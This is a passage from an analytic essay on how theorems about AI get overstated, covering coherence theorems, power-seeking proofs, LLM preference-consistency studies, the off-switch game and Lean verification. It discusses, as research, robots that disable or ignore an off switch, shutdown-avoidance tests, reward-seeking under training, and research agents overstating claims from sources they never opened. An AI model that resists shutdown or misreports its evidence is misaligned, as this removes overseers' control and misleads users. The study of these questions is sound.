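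Papers with larger samples were no more likely to use generics, so the wording didn't reflect how much evidence they had. In three further experiments with 1,578 participants, readers judged findings more important when a generic described them. For example, they judged "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information" more important than a version that began "Some people with dysphoria were" and ended "under certain circumstances".

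Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople considered scientific generics more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. Two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated them higher still. A scientist may therefore write a generic with exceptions in mind that readers don't think of.

"Optimal policies tend to seek power" is also a generic. It includes "tend to" but doesn't specify which environments it covers. Wilson (2020), in *Constraints on generality*, points out that generics by definition omit the conditions under which they are true, and those conditions are a major part of a theorem's content.

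### Summaries by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten language models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a generic claim, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. By this standard, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

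Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made the summaries worse. With that instruction, ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 80, though Claude's fell to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of full medical articles with summaries experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries.

Some of the changes they counted are slight, such as replacing "was common" with "is common". They checked only whether the original text had drawn the broader conclusions, not whether those conclusions were justified. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

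In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems on a harder task, writing a report from many sources. A language model looked for evidence for and against each report's main claims in the documents the report cited, then scored each claim from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the claim was materially stronger than the evidence. On one set of research questions, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims scored 3 or more, compared with 52 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93 percent of Gemini Deep Research's.

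The systems overstated claims partly because they hadn't opened most of their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Giving them the full documents or instructing them to match their claims to the evidence each helped somewhat. Doing both reduced the share of overstated claims from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5.

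The exact rates are uncertain because a human reader agreed with only 62 percent of the scores of 3 or more that they checked. One question was about mathematics, specifically the sunflower conjecture in combinatorics. Singha Roy and colleagues give it as an example of a request for an overview, where systems may merge several results into one conclusion or generalize from a single finding. They give no separate rate for mathematics.

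### Complaints about "mathiness"

Two well-known criticisms concern mathematics, though neither measures how often the problem occurs. In the first, *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Romer (2015) accused several fellow economists of mixing words and symbols in a way that leaves "ample room for slippage" between them. For example, Michele Boldrin and David Levine called a model "perfectly competitive" although it begins with an innovator who is the only seller of a new product.

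His most detailed example is a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. In their model, the economy's growth rate settles at a positive number γ under an assumption that is hard to justify. They proposed a more plausible one, that new knowledge arrives from outside at a very low rate β, and called the two versions "observationally equivalent". Romer objected that the answer depends on the order in which one takes two limits:

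- If β is fixed and time goes to infinity, growth approaches γ.
- If the date is fixed and β goes to zero, growth approaches zero.

To simplify, suppose that growth starts only when the new knowledge arrives, after 1/β years. If β is 1/10,000, there is no growth for ten thousand years. On any date economists choose to make their observations, a low enough β gives almost no growth. So the two versions are not observationally equivalent in the ordinary sense.

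Romer feared that readers who can't tell mathiness from careful theory would stop checking the mathematics, and that authors would then stop taking care over it. But he picked his examples from his own field, mostly from his opponents in a long dispute, so they don't show how common mathiness is. Noah Smith replied in *paul romer on mathiness* (2015) that mathiness is found throughout macroeconomic theory, not just in the papers Romer named. The political economist Matthew Watson questioned Romer's assumption that every problem of social organization has one right answer. His criticism may be fair for economics in general, but it doesn't affect the objection about limits.

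The economist Brad DeLong largely agreed with Romer about mathiness. In Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, he described one form of it as claiming that what is true of a restricted class of theories is true of the world. But the two disagreed about a paper by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. Romer criticized its theory, drawing on work by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, while DeLong wrote in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that it was Krusell and Smith who were guilty of mathiness. If two economists who both use the term can't agree on such a prominent case, anyone who wants to count cases will need a stricter definition.

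*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, criticizes theorems that make a paper seem authoritative without supporting its main claims. One of its examples is a paper by Steinhardt himself. Another is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. That paper included a proof that Adam works on convex problems, which are shaped like a single valley, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong.

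Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts replied that a faster, messier literature may make more progress. Lipton and Steinhardt conceded that a landmark 2012 paper on image recognition was worth publishing before its authors had tested which of its techniques mattered. This is a good defence of leaving out slow experiments, but a weaker defence of adding a theorem that doesn't support the paper's claims.

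### What should carry over to theorems

Citation habits probably carry over best from experimental papers to mathematical ones. A writer who relies on a review instead of the original paper saves the same effort whether the paper contains an experiment or a proof. Press offices also have much the same incentives in both cases, and the press release about the containment theorem did overstate it.

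Two correct theorems can't contradict each other the way experiments can, so the closest equivalent to ignoring contrary evidence is ignoring papers that show where a theorem doesn't apply. One valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, so repeated citation adds no support to it, but it can make an unproved bridging claim seem well established.

The tests for unqualified language would need changing to work on summaries of theorems. Peters and Chin-Yee's method would count "every bounded sequence that never decreases converges" as a broad conclusion because it is in the present tense, but it states a theorem correctly. A reader needs to check whether the summary includes the theorem's conditions.

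It's hard to guess whether the error rate for theorems would be higher or lower than in medicine. Theorems often redefine ordinary words, as Turner and colleagues did with "power", and the medical studies provide little evidence about that kind of mistake. On the other hand, a theorem usually states its main conditions in one place, while the limits of a clinical trial may be scattered over several pages.

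### How to measure it

A study could start with forty theorems, half from arguments about AI and half from elsewhere, and a random sample of fifty passages describing each theorem. The passages should come from papers, posts, press releases and machine summaries. Before anyone reads them, a mathematician would list each theorem's conditions and defined terms. Two people would then compare each passage with its theorem's list, without knowing who wrote the passage. They could mark a passage as an overstatement only if they described a case that the passage covers and the theorem doesn't.

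If the true error rate were 17 percent, as in medicine, 2,000 independent passages would give an estimate accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points (at 95 percent confidence). But people copy summaries from one another, so passages about the same theorem will tend to share mistakes. With a correlation of 0.1 between such passages, the margin grows to about 4 points. Adding theorems would therefore improve the estimate more than adding passages about the same ones.

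Researchers would also need to find out which omissions matter. They could show some readers the summary and others the full theorem, then ask both groups whether the theorem applies to several cases, including one where the condition the summary omits fails. If both groups did equally well, the omission would be harmless for readers like them.

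## What is left of an argument when its theorem does not apply

Someone who learns that a summary overstated a theorem may overcorrect and decide that the conclusion is false because the theorem cited for it does not apply. If the conclusion is that some AI system is dangerous, overcorrection could do more harm than the original overstatement.

### Why a failed condition is not a refutation

When a theorem's condition fails, its conclusion may still be true. For example, every whole number that ends in 0 is divisible by 5, but so is 35, which doesn't end in 0.

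When a theorem is an "if and only if" statement, though, a failed condition does refute the conclusion. For instance, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that an agent with a preferential gap isn't an expected utility maximizer. But the theorem isn't about danger, so it doesn't follow that the agent is harmless.

The same point holds for probabilities. Suppose an office manager thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a program will finish the staff rota by noon. A colleague tells her about a theorem that the program always finishes within an hour if no two requests for leave clash. She hasn't read the requests, but she thinks there is a 43 percent chance that none of them clash. She now expects the program to finish by noon if none clash, and still gives it a 30 percent chance if some do, so her overall estimate rises to about 60 percent (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.3).

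Then she finds two requests that clash. The theorem doesn't apply to this rota, so she goes back to a 30 percent chance of finishing by noon. Zero would be right only if a clash made that impossible, which nobody has proved.

She might end up below 30 percent if she had already suspected that clashes slow the program down. Suppose she had put the chance of a clash at 50 percent, and the chance of finishing by noon at 40 percent without a clash and 20 percent with one. Her estimate would still have started at 30 percent and risen to 60, but it would have fallen to 20 when she found the clash.

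### Three roles for a theorem

How far confidence should fall depends on the theorem's role in the argument.

| Role | Test | Effect on confidence if the theorem doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Only support | Cross out the theorem and every step that relies on it. No reason for the conclusion remains. | It returns to about where it was before the theorem. |
| One support among several | Other reasons remain, and they don't depend on the condition that failed. | It falls part of the way. |
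| Illustration | The whole argument works without the theorem and is just as convincing. | It hardly changes. |

The argument about bank capital, for example, is that shareholders who bear less risk should accept a lower return. The Modigliani–Miller theorem shows this exactly in an ideal case, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the theorem.

An argument can also seem to have more supports than it does. Elliott Thornley's 2023 post, published under the username EJT, quotes Yudkowsky describing the coherence theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". But the theorems about preferences all assume completeness in some form, so none of them applies to an agent with preferential gaps, and for this purpose they count as one support.

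### Pressure without a theorem

Shah argues that maximizing some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as "technically sound", but replies that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace agrees that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some kinds more likely, which may be the connection Shah's argument misses.

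Her example is a digital assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and finally saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than they had for $5. If the assistant really wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

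So Grace focuses on what an agent's behaviour comes from. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second is more likely to drive off once the argument is over.

She describes three ways such pressure could work. An agent may correct its own inconsistencies, its designers may correct them or select systems with fewer, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. She expects the resulting agents to be more goal-directed, because an agent that works for something one day and against it the next achieves less.

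None of this requires a theorem, so the objection that the coherence theorems assume completeness doesn't apply. But it doesn't establish everything people wanted from the theorems. In another of Grace's examples, a creature is indifferent to trading blue balls for a red one at any rate from ten to fifteen. She thinks pressure towards coherence would probably lead it to settle on a single rate, such as twelve.

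If the creature would also sell at any price in that range, a dealer could sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones and buy the ball back for ten. That is a good reason to change. The creature could avoid the loss by settling on one price, or by remembering that it gave up fifteen blue balls and refusing to sell for ten, as Thornley's policy recommends. Grace's argument is therefore a better reason to expect agents that don't waste things than to expect agents with complete preferences.

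A commenter on EJT's post pointed out that such a policy uses memory, which the agent might put to better use. This could create some pressure towards a single price. But working out a complete set of preferences takes resources too, and nobody has shown which would take more for an advanced AI.

Grace concludes only that coherence pushes "at least weakly" towards risk. She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong, and notes that people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that the arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

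### Dangerous agents that break the axioms

A machine that would take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible could have a single preferential gap, between two shades of paint for the factory door. Because of that gap, the machine isn't an expected utility maximizer, but it is no less dangerous. Habryka made this kind of reply to Thornley, and another commenter on EJT's post noted that adding a trivial gap turns any maximizer into a non-maximizer.

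The example refutes the claim that an agent must satisfy the axioms to be dangerous. It doesn't show that the gaps in real systems will be trivial. Thornley answered that an agent can have any number of gaps and may behave quite differently from a maximizer. For instance, a gap between being switched off now and being switched off later could matter much more than one about paint.

The same commenter argued that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding agents precisely, will probably get something close to an expected utility maximizer. Thornley said that this "could well be right". He mainly wanted to refute the idea that a powerful agent that doesn't start out as a maximizer will later become one because of the theorems or money pumps. So even the leading critic of the coherence theorems accepts that their conclusion could be roughly true for other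 reasons.

Shah asks for a separate argument that AI systems will have goals, and one possible argument is commercial. Customers will pay for a system that can finish a month-long project with little supervision. To do that, the system has to keep working towards the result when its first attempts fail, which is roughly what people mean by pursuing a goal. This argument doesn't assume completeness, but it has weak points of its own. For example, a system might drop the goal when the project ends.

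### How consistent language models' preferences are

Researchers can also measure how consistent the preferences of existing systems are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. The outcomes came from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent.

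This is good evidence against cycles but little evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but someone who is indifferent between two identical pots of money has complete preferences without being decisive. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so a model with a preferential gap would have had to choose anyway.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" in another sense. Its "completeness index" is the probability that a model picks one of the options on the menu, so a model with many preferential gaps could get a perfect score.

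Forcing a choice can also create the appearance of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from their data that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o compared lives from different countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The model chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. When the researchers removed the midpoint, it favoured some countries again.

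A neutral answer could mean that the model is indifferent, that it has a preferential gap, or just that it has learned to give neutral answers to such questions. Thornley's test could help distinguish the first two. If the model chooses to save 101 people from either country over 100 from the other, it was probably indifferent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) did test improved options, though for a different purpose. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. As an outcome improves, a consistent model should never become less likely to choose it over the same statement. On average, models met this standard in 59.5 percent of cases, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, met it in 80.1 percent. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better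 one about 97 percent of the time.

The standard is strict, since a model fails if its rate of choosing an outcome dips from 50 to 48 percent at a single step. Most of the curves rose fairly steadily overall. The test also can't detect preferential gaps, because a model that stayed at 50 percent while the outcome improved would pass.

Studies disagree about whether consistency increases with capability. Ajayi and colleagues found no clear increase. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3 percent, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

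In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that the choices had consequences. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

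*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found persists after rewording and translation into seven languages, but argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that models "observably fall short" of maximizing expected utility.

These studies give moderate support to the claim that more capable models have fewer preference cycles, and none to the claim that they have no preferential gaps. Anyone who expected AI to be consistent only because of the coherence theorems now has some direct evidence for part of that belief. But choosing consistently between short descriptions is very different from pursuing one goal for months.

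### Power-seeking before and after the theorems

Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, years before Turner and his colleagues proved anything about it. They reasoned informally, along the lines that a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. For a reader who already found this convincing, the power-seeking theorems are an illustration, so it makes little difference that a randomly moving ghost in Pac-Man can stop them from applying.

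For another reader, the theorems may be the only support. Someone who thought the coffee example treated machines too much like people, and changed their mind only because of a proof, should change it back on learning that the proof doesn't cover real systems. Thorstad's objection, that agents don't pursue everything useful to them, applies to the informal argument as well as to the theorems.

Tests of existing models provide another kind of support. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. The stated preferences of larger models were more opposed to power gained by force, while those of models of all sizes were moderately favourable to other kinds of power. Larger models' stated preferences were also less favourable to future changes in their values. The result about force is reassuring, unlike the one about value changes, but both rely on stated preferences.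 Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

Other researchers test behaviour directly. Wang and colleagues describe a game by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck in which a model tries to earn points but is penalised, for example by being shut down, if it earns the maximum. If models regularly gave up points to stay on, that would be evidence of shutdown avoidance whether or not the game had the symmetry that Turner's theorems require. If they regularly accepted shutdown, that would be evidence against shutdown avoidance, though weaker evidence about systems much more capable than those tested.

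### When a neighbouring theorem covers the gap

Sometimes a different theorem applies where the first one does not, as with the impossibility theorems about voting that Habryka used as a comparison. In the best known, Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single voter always gets their way.

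A commenter on EJT's post replied that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable. Those ballots aren't rankings. But Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about tactical voting doesn't require rankings. He proved that if a method doesn't use chance, allows at least three possible winners and doesn't give one person all the power, the best way for someone to vote sometimes depends on how others vote.

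Approval voting is an example. Suppose a voter likes the left-wing candidate best, then the centrist, then the right-winger. She should approve the centrist if the close race is between the centrist and the right-winger, but not if it is between the centrist and the left-winger.

The commenter's other example was a method that elects each candidate with a probability equal to their share of the vote. Someone else then mentioned a theorem by Aanund Hylland that extends Gibbard's result to methods that use chance. Roughly, if a candidate who is everyone's favourite must always win, the only methods that never reward tactical voting are those that pick a voter at random and elect that voter's favourite. The commenter's method is equivalent to this, so it is the one exception that Hylland's theorem allows.

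When a theorem does not apply, a related theorem can replace it only if the related theorem's conditions hold in that case and its conclusion is strong enough to support the next step of the argument. Gibbard's theorem meets both requirements if the argument is that approval voting has some defect. It does not meet the second if the argument is about group rankings, because the theorem is not about group rankings.

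A theorem related to the coherence theorems doesn't assume complete preferences. A commenter suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it picked a utility function at random and then maximized it, and Thornley replied that this roughly matches an existing theorem. The theorem's implications for the agent's behaviour depend on which utility functions the agent might pick. If they all favour having more resources, the agent will seek resources much as an ordinary maximizer would. If some favour staying on and others favour being switched off, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will resist shutdown.

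Real systems are never optimal, so the 2021 theorem on power-seeking does not apply to them. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem still can, because it requires only that a system be retargetable and so covers many agents that aren't optimal. Tarsney's results likewise cover goals that the earlier theorems leave out.

### When confidence should fall

Some arguments have no neighbouring theorem or other support. If a person expected advanced AI to maximize expected utility only because they thought someone had proved it, their confidence should fall to where it was before they heard of the proof. They may quickly think of other reasons, but they should ask whether those reasons would have convinced them if they had never heard of the theorem.

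Misstating a theorem doesn't make a writer's conclusion false, but it can be a reason to trust the writer a little less. If their most prominent argument depends on the misstated theorem, readers should check their other premises more carefully and may become less confident in anything else they accepted on the writer's word.

Thornley was mainly denying that the theorems and money pumps give much reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences. Habryka thought that he needed a more compelling argument against completeness, but Thornley could make his point without showing that the AI's preferences will be incomplete. The burden of proof is on anyone who claims that they will be complete.

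One commenter on EJT's post suggested that complete preferences are a small fraction of the possible ones. If ties and unranked pairs are allowed, there are 6,942 transitive ways to order five options, and only 541 of them are complete. But training doesn't pick an ordering at random, just as it doesn't pick a random relabelling of a reward function. Someone who uses this count to predict that advanced AI will have incomplete preferences, or who concludes from incompleteness that it will be safe, is making a new claim that also needs support.

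## How to state what a theorem about AI shows

Writers can avoid most overstatements by checking a summary against the theorem before they publish it, and readers can run the same check on other people's summaries. It has seven steps:

1. Find the exact statement of the theorem in the latest version of the paper.
2. List its conditions, including any built into the definitions.
3. Replace each defined word with its definition.
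4. Read the quantifiers aloud ("for every", "for most", "there is").
5. Drop one condition at a time and look for a case in which the conclusion fails.
6. Write down each bridging claim separately, with the evidence for it.
7. Add a sentence on what the theorem doesn't show.

A short summary can't include every condition because, as Shah pointed out, many are in the notation. Looking for counterexamples helps a writer decide which conditions to keep.

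### The off-switch game

Reassuring theorems need as much care as alarming ones. For example, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) proves a theorem that people often summarize as "an uncertain robot will let itself be switched off".

In the model, a robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The robot doesn't know U, but it assigns a probability to each possible value. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. The robot picks the option with the highest expected value for the person.

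Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1.

| What the robot does | If the action is worth +2 | If it is worth −1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Defers to someone who errs with probability e | 2(1 − e) | −e | 1 − 1.5e |

The theorem shows that if the person is rational, deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off. If the robot also assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, deferring is strictly better than both. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is higher. Deferring is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is better than acting when U is negative and better than switching off when U is positive.

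"Rational" here means that the person allows the action exactly when its true value to her is zero or more. A sensible doctor who can't yet tell whether a new drug is safe doesn't meet this condition, because she may approve a harmful one. A robot that is sure an action is good but can't tell whether it is worth 2 or 54 doesn't count as "uncertain".

The set-up also assumes that the robot aims to benefit the person, that its probabilities are correct, and that it knows her decision depends on U. It assumes too that waiting carries no penalty, that the game is played only once, and that the robot can learn more about U only from her decision.

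The theorem covers every set of probabilities that gives some chance to both good and bad values, but it sets no minimum on the benefit of deferring. If the robot gives a 99 percent chance to +2 and a 1 percent chance to −1, deferring to a perfect judge gains only 0.01. If the delay reduced the value to the person by 0.02, acting at once would be better.

### Dropping the conditions

If the person errs with probability e, deferring in the example yields 1 − 1.5e, which is more than 0.5 only when e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a fairly accurate estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

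A robot that is certain of an action's value, U, gains nothing by deferring to a person, and loses if the person might be wrong. If the robot knows that the action is worth 2 and the person wrongly stops it one time in a hundred, deferring yields 1.98 on average instead of 2.

For beliefs shaped like a bell curve, a second theorem combines uncertainty and human error in one formula:

gain from deferring = σ² × T − |μ| × C

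Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. T is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. So the robot does better by deferring if it is uncertain enough and her decisions follow the action's value closely enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from their analysis that the more uncertain the robot is, the stronger its incentive to preserve its off switch. Their graphs of this relationship use bell curves, and the conclusion can be false for other beliefs. Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 90 percent chance of being worth −0.1 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 5.9. The average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 1.8 instead of 1.5, so the robot is more uncertain than in the first example. Yet deferring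 to a perfect judge now yields an average of 0.59, a gain of 0.09, compared with a gain of 0.5 in the first example.

The same paper warns designers against adding uncertainty for its own sake. In its simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

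A robot can also do better by not deferring if it has another source of information. If the person errs one time in five, deferring yields 0.7, but a robot that could disable the switch, run a reliable test of the action and then decide would get 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of the model.

Later researchers relaxed some of the conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. It describes the original paper's bell curves and formula for human error as typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that if the person is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone. This implies that a robot without uncertainty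 will disable the switch, but it doesn't imply that a robot with uncertainty will leave it alone.

### A robot with a sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on something only the person knows. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmer has typed a plus for a minus, so that the robot calculates 54 instead of −50.

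The faulty robot is uncertain about the person's goals, but it believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. If she orders it to shut down, it carries on, because it values shutdown at 0. In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is bad, and she loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she would be better off without the robot, whatever orders she gives.

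Carey compares this with a robot that has a built-in rule to obey shutdown orders. The person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. Her payoff is 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal without passing through the state in which the button works, it will do so, and she again suffers large losses.

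Carey accepts that the original theorems hold if the robot's probabilities and reward function contain no errors. He objects to relying on that condition because people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of such errors to future work.

To apply the theorem to a real system, someone would need to support at least four bridging claims.

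| Bridging claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system's goal is the person's benefit. | The model assumes it. In the OpenAI training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, later versions of o3 sided more with their grader than earlier ones did. |
| The system gives some probability to the truth about what benefits her. | A single sign error makes this false in Carey's example. |
| She can judge its plans well enough. | This varies. Most people can judge a dinner menu, but few can judge a million lines of code. |
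| Waiting is cheap, and the system can't do better by disabling the switch and finding out more. | This also varies. Waiting is expensive for a car about to hit something. |

### Three summaries of one theorem

The summary "An uncertain robot will let itself be switched off" is too strong, because Carey's faulty robot is uncertain in the ordinary sense and still ignores the order to shut down.

The summary "In one toy model, a robot might sometimes let a person switch it off" is true but too weak. It omits that the theorem holds for a very wide range of beliefs, and it doesn't explain why the robot would defer. An engineer who read only this would miss the useful suggestion to build systems that treat a person's decision to stop them as evidence about what she wants.

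An accurate summary might read:

In a simple model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person and can wait for her approval without making the outcome worse by waiting. If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting without asking, and waiting is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. If she makes mistakes, acting without asking can be better. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that has the wrong idea of what is good for her.

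### What a proof checker certifies

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. Lean is the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now check their own papers in Lean. More theorems about AI will therefore probably come with an assurance that they were checked in Lean.

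In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask when someone says a proof has been checked in Lean. Does the formal statement match the English one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof?

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepts as a meaningful statement, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. If the mistake had instead made the statement too easy, for example by limiting it to positive numbers below ten, Lean would have accepted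 a proof of something that isn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

Such mismatches occur in practice, though not always by mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical results. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with code for one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who saw the two together could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

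The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of how to establish and state what a theorem shows. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had included a formal statement of the hypothesis in their project, so it was in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, before anyone had a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks: experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

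Two of those checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he built one of them after people found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding such bugs. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) says the checks establish the result but don't explain the proof.

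If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes these checks, "The Riemann hypothesis is true" is an accurate summary, because number theorists agree on what the hypothesis means and it is about numbers. A theorem about AI that passes the same checks still needs a bridging claim, which says that its definitions fit real people and systems. For example, someone could formalize the off-switch theorem in Lean with a definition called "Rational", and the proof would still compile if they renamed it "Tall" throughout. The proof would show that deferring is best for the AI when the person meets the definition, but not that any real person meets it.

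### A new result about training

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A summary could easily overstate this prediction as "researchers have proved that training makes AI seek reward".

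*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows what the mathematics in this area can establish, using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers earn an average reward of 0.8 while short ones earn 0.4. If a training step makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, two-thirds of the answers will be long afterward, although nobody rewarded length itself. The equation gives the change in the share of long answers (2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6) as the covariance between length and reward (0.1) divided by the average reward (0.6).

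In this kind of work, a "trait" is whatever a scoring function measures in the model's output. A rise in "reward-seeking" is a rise in a score, and connecting that score to what the model is aiming at requires a separate argument. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports that the equation closely tracked the change in the trait in a small artificial case where every term could be calculated exactly, and then tests it on small language models. Using the equation to forecast the training of a much larger model would also require knowing how traits and rewards will correlate during that training.

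Dropping "for a fixed amount of computing" changes the prediction. A company that adds new environments usually adds computing power too, and the original prediction doesn't cover that case. An earlier post on the same idea, *Physics of RL*, sets a good example by labelling its claims. The statement that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely is a "hypothesis", the scaling laws hold "in my toy model", and the advice on what to study next is an "opinion".

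A summary can also overstate who believes something. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research helped write the December framework, but Apollo Research notes that the broader judgments about reducing AI risk are those of the Apollo authors alone. It would therefore be wrong to write that "OpenAI and Anthropic researchers agree that this is how to make AI safer", even if every equation is correct.

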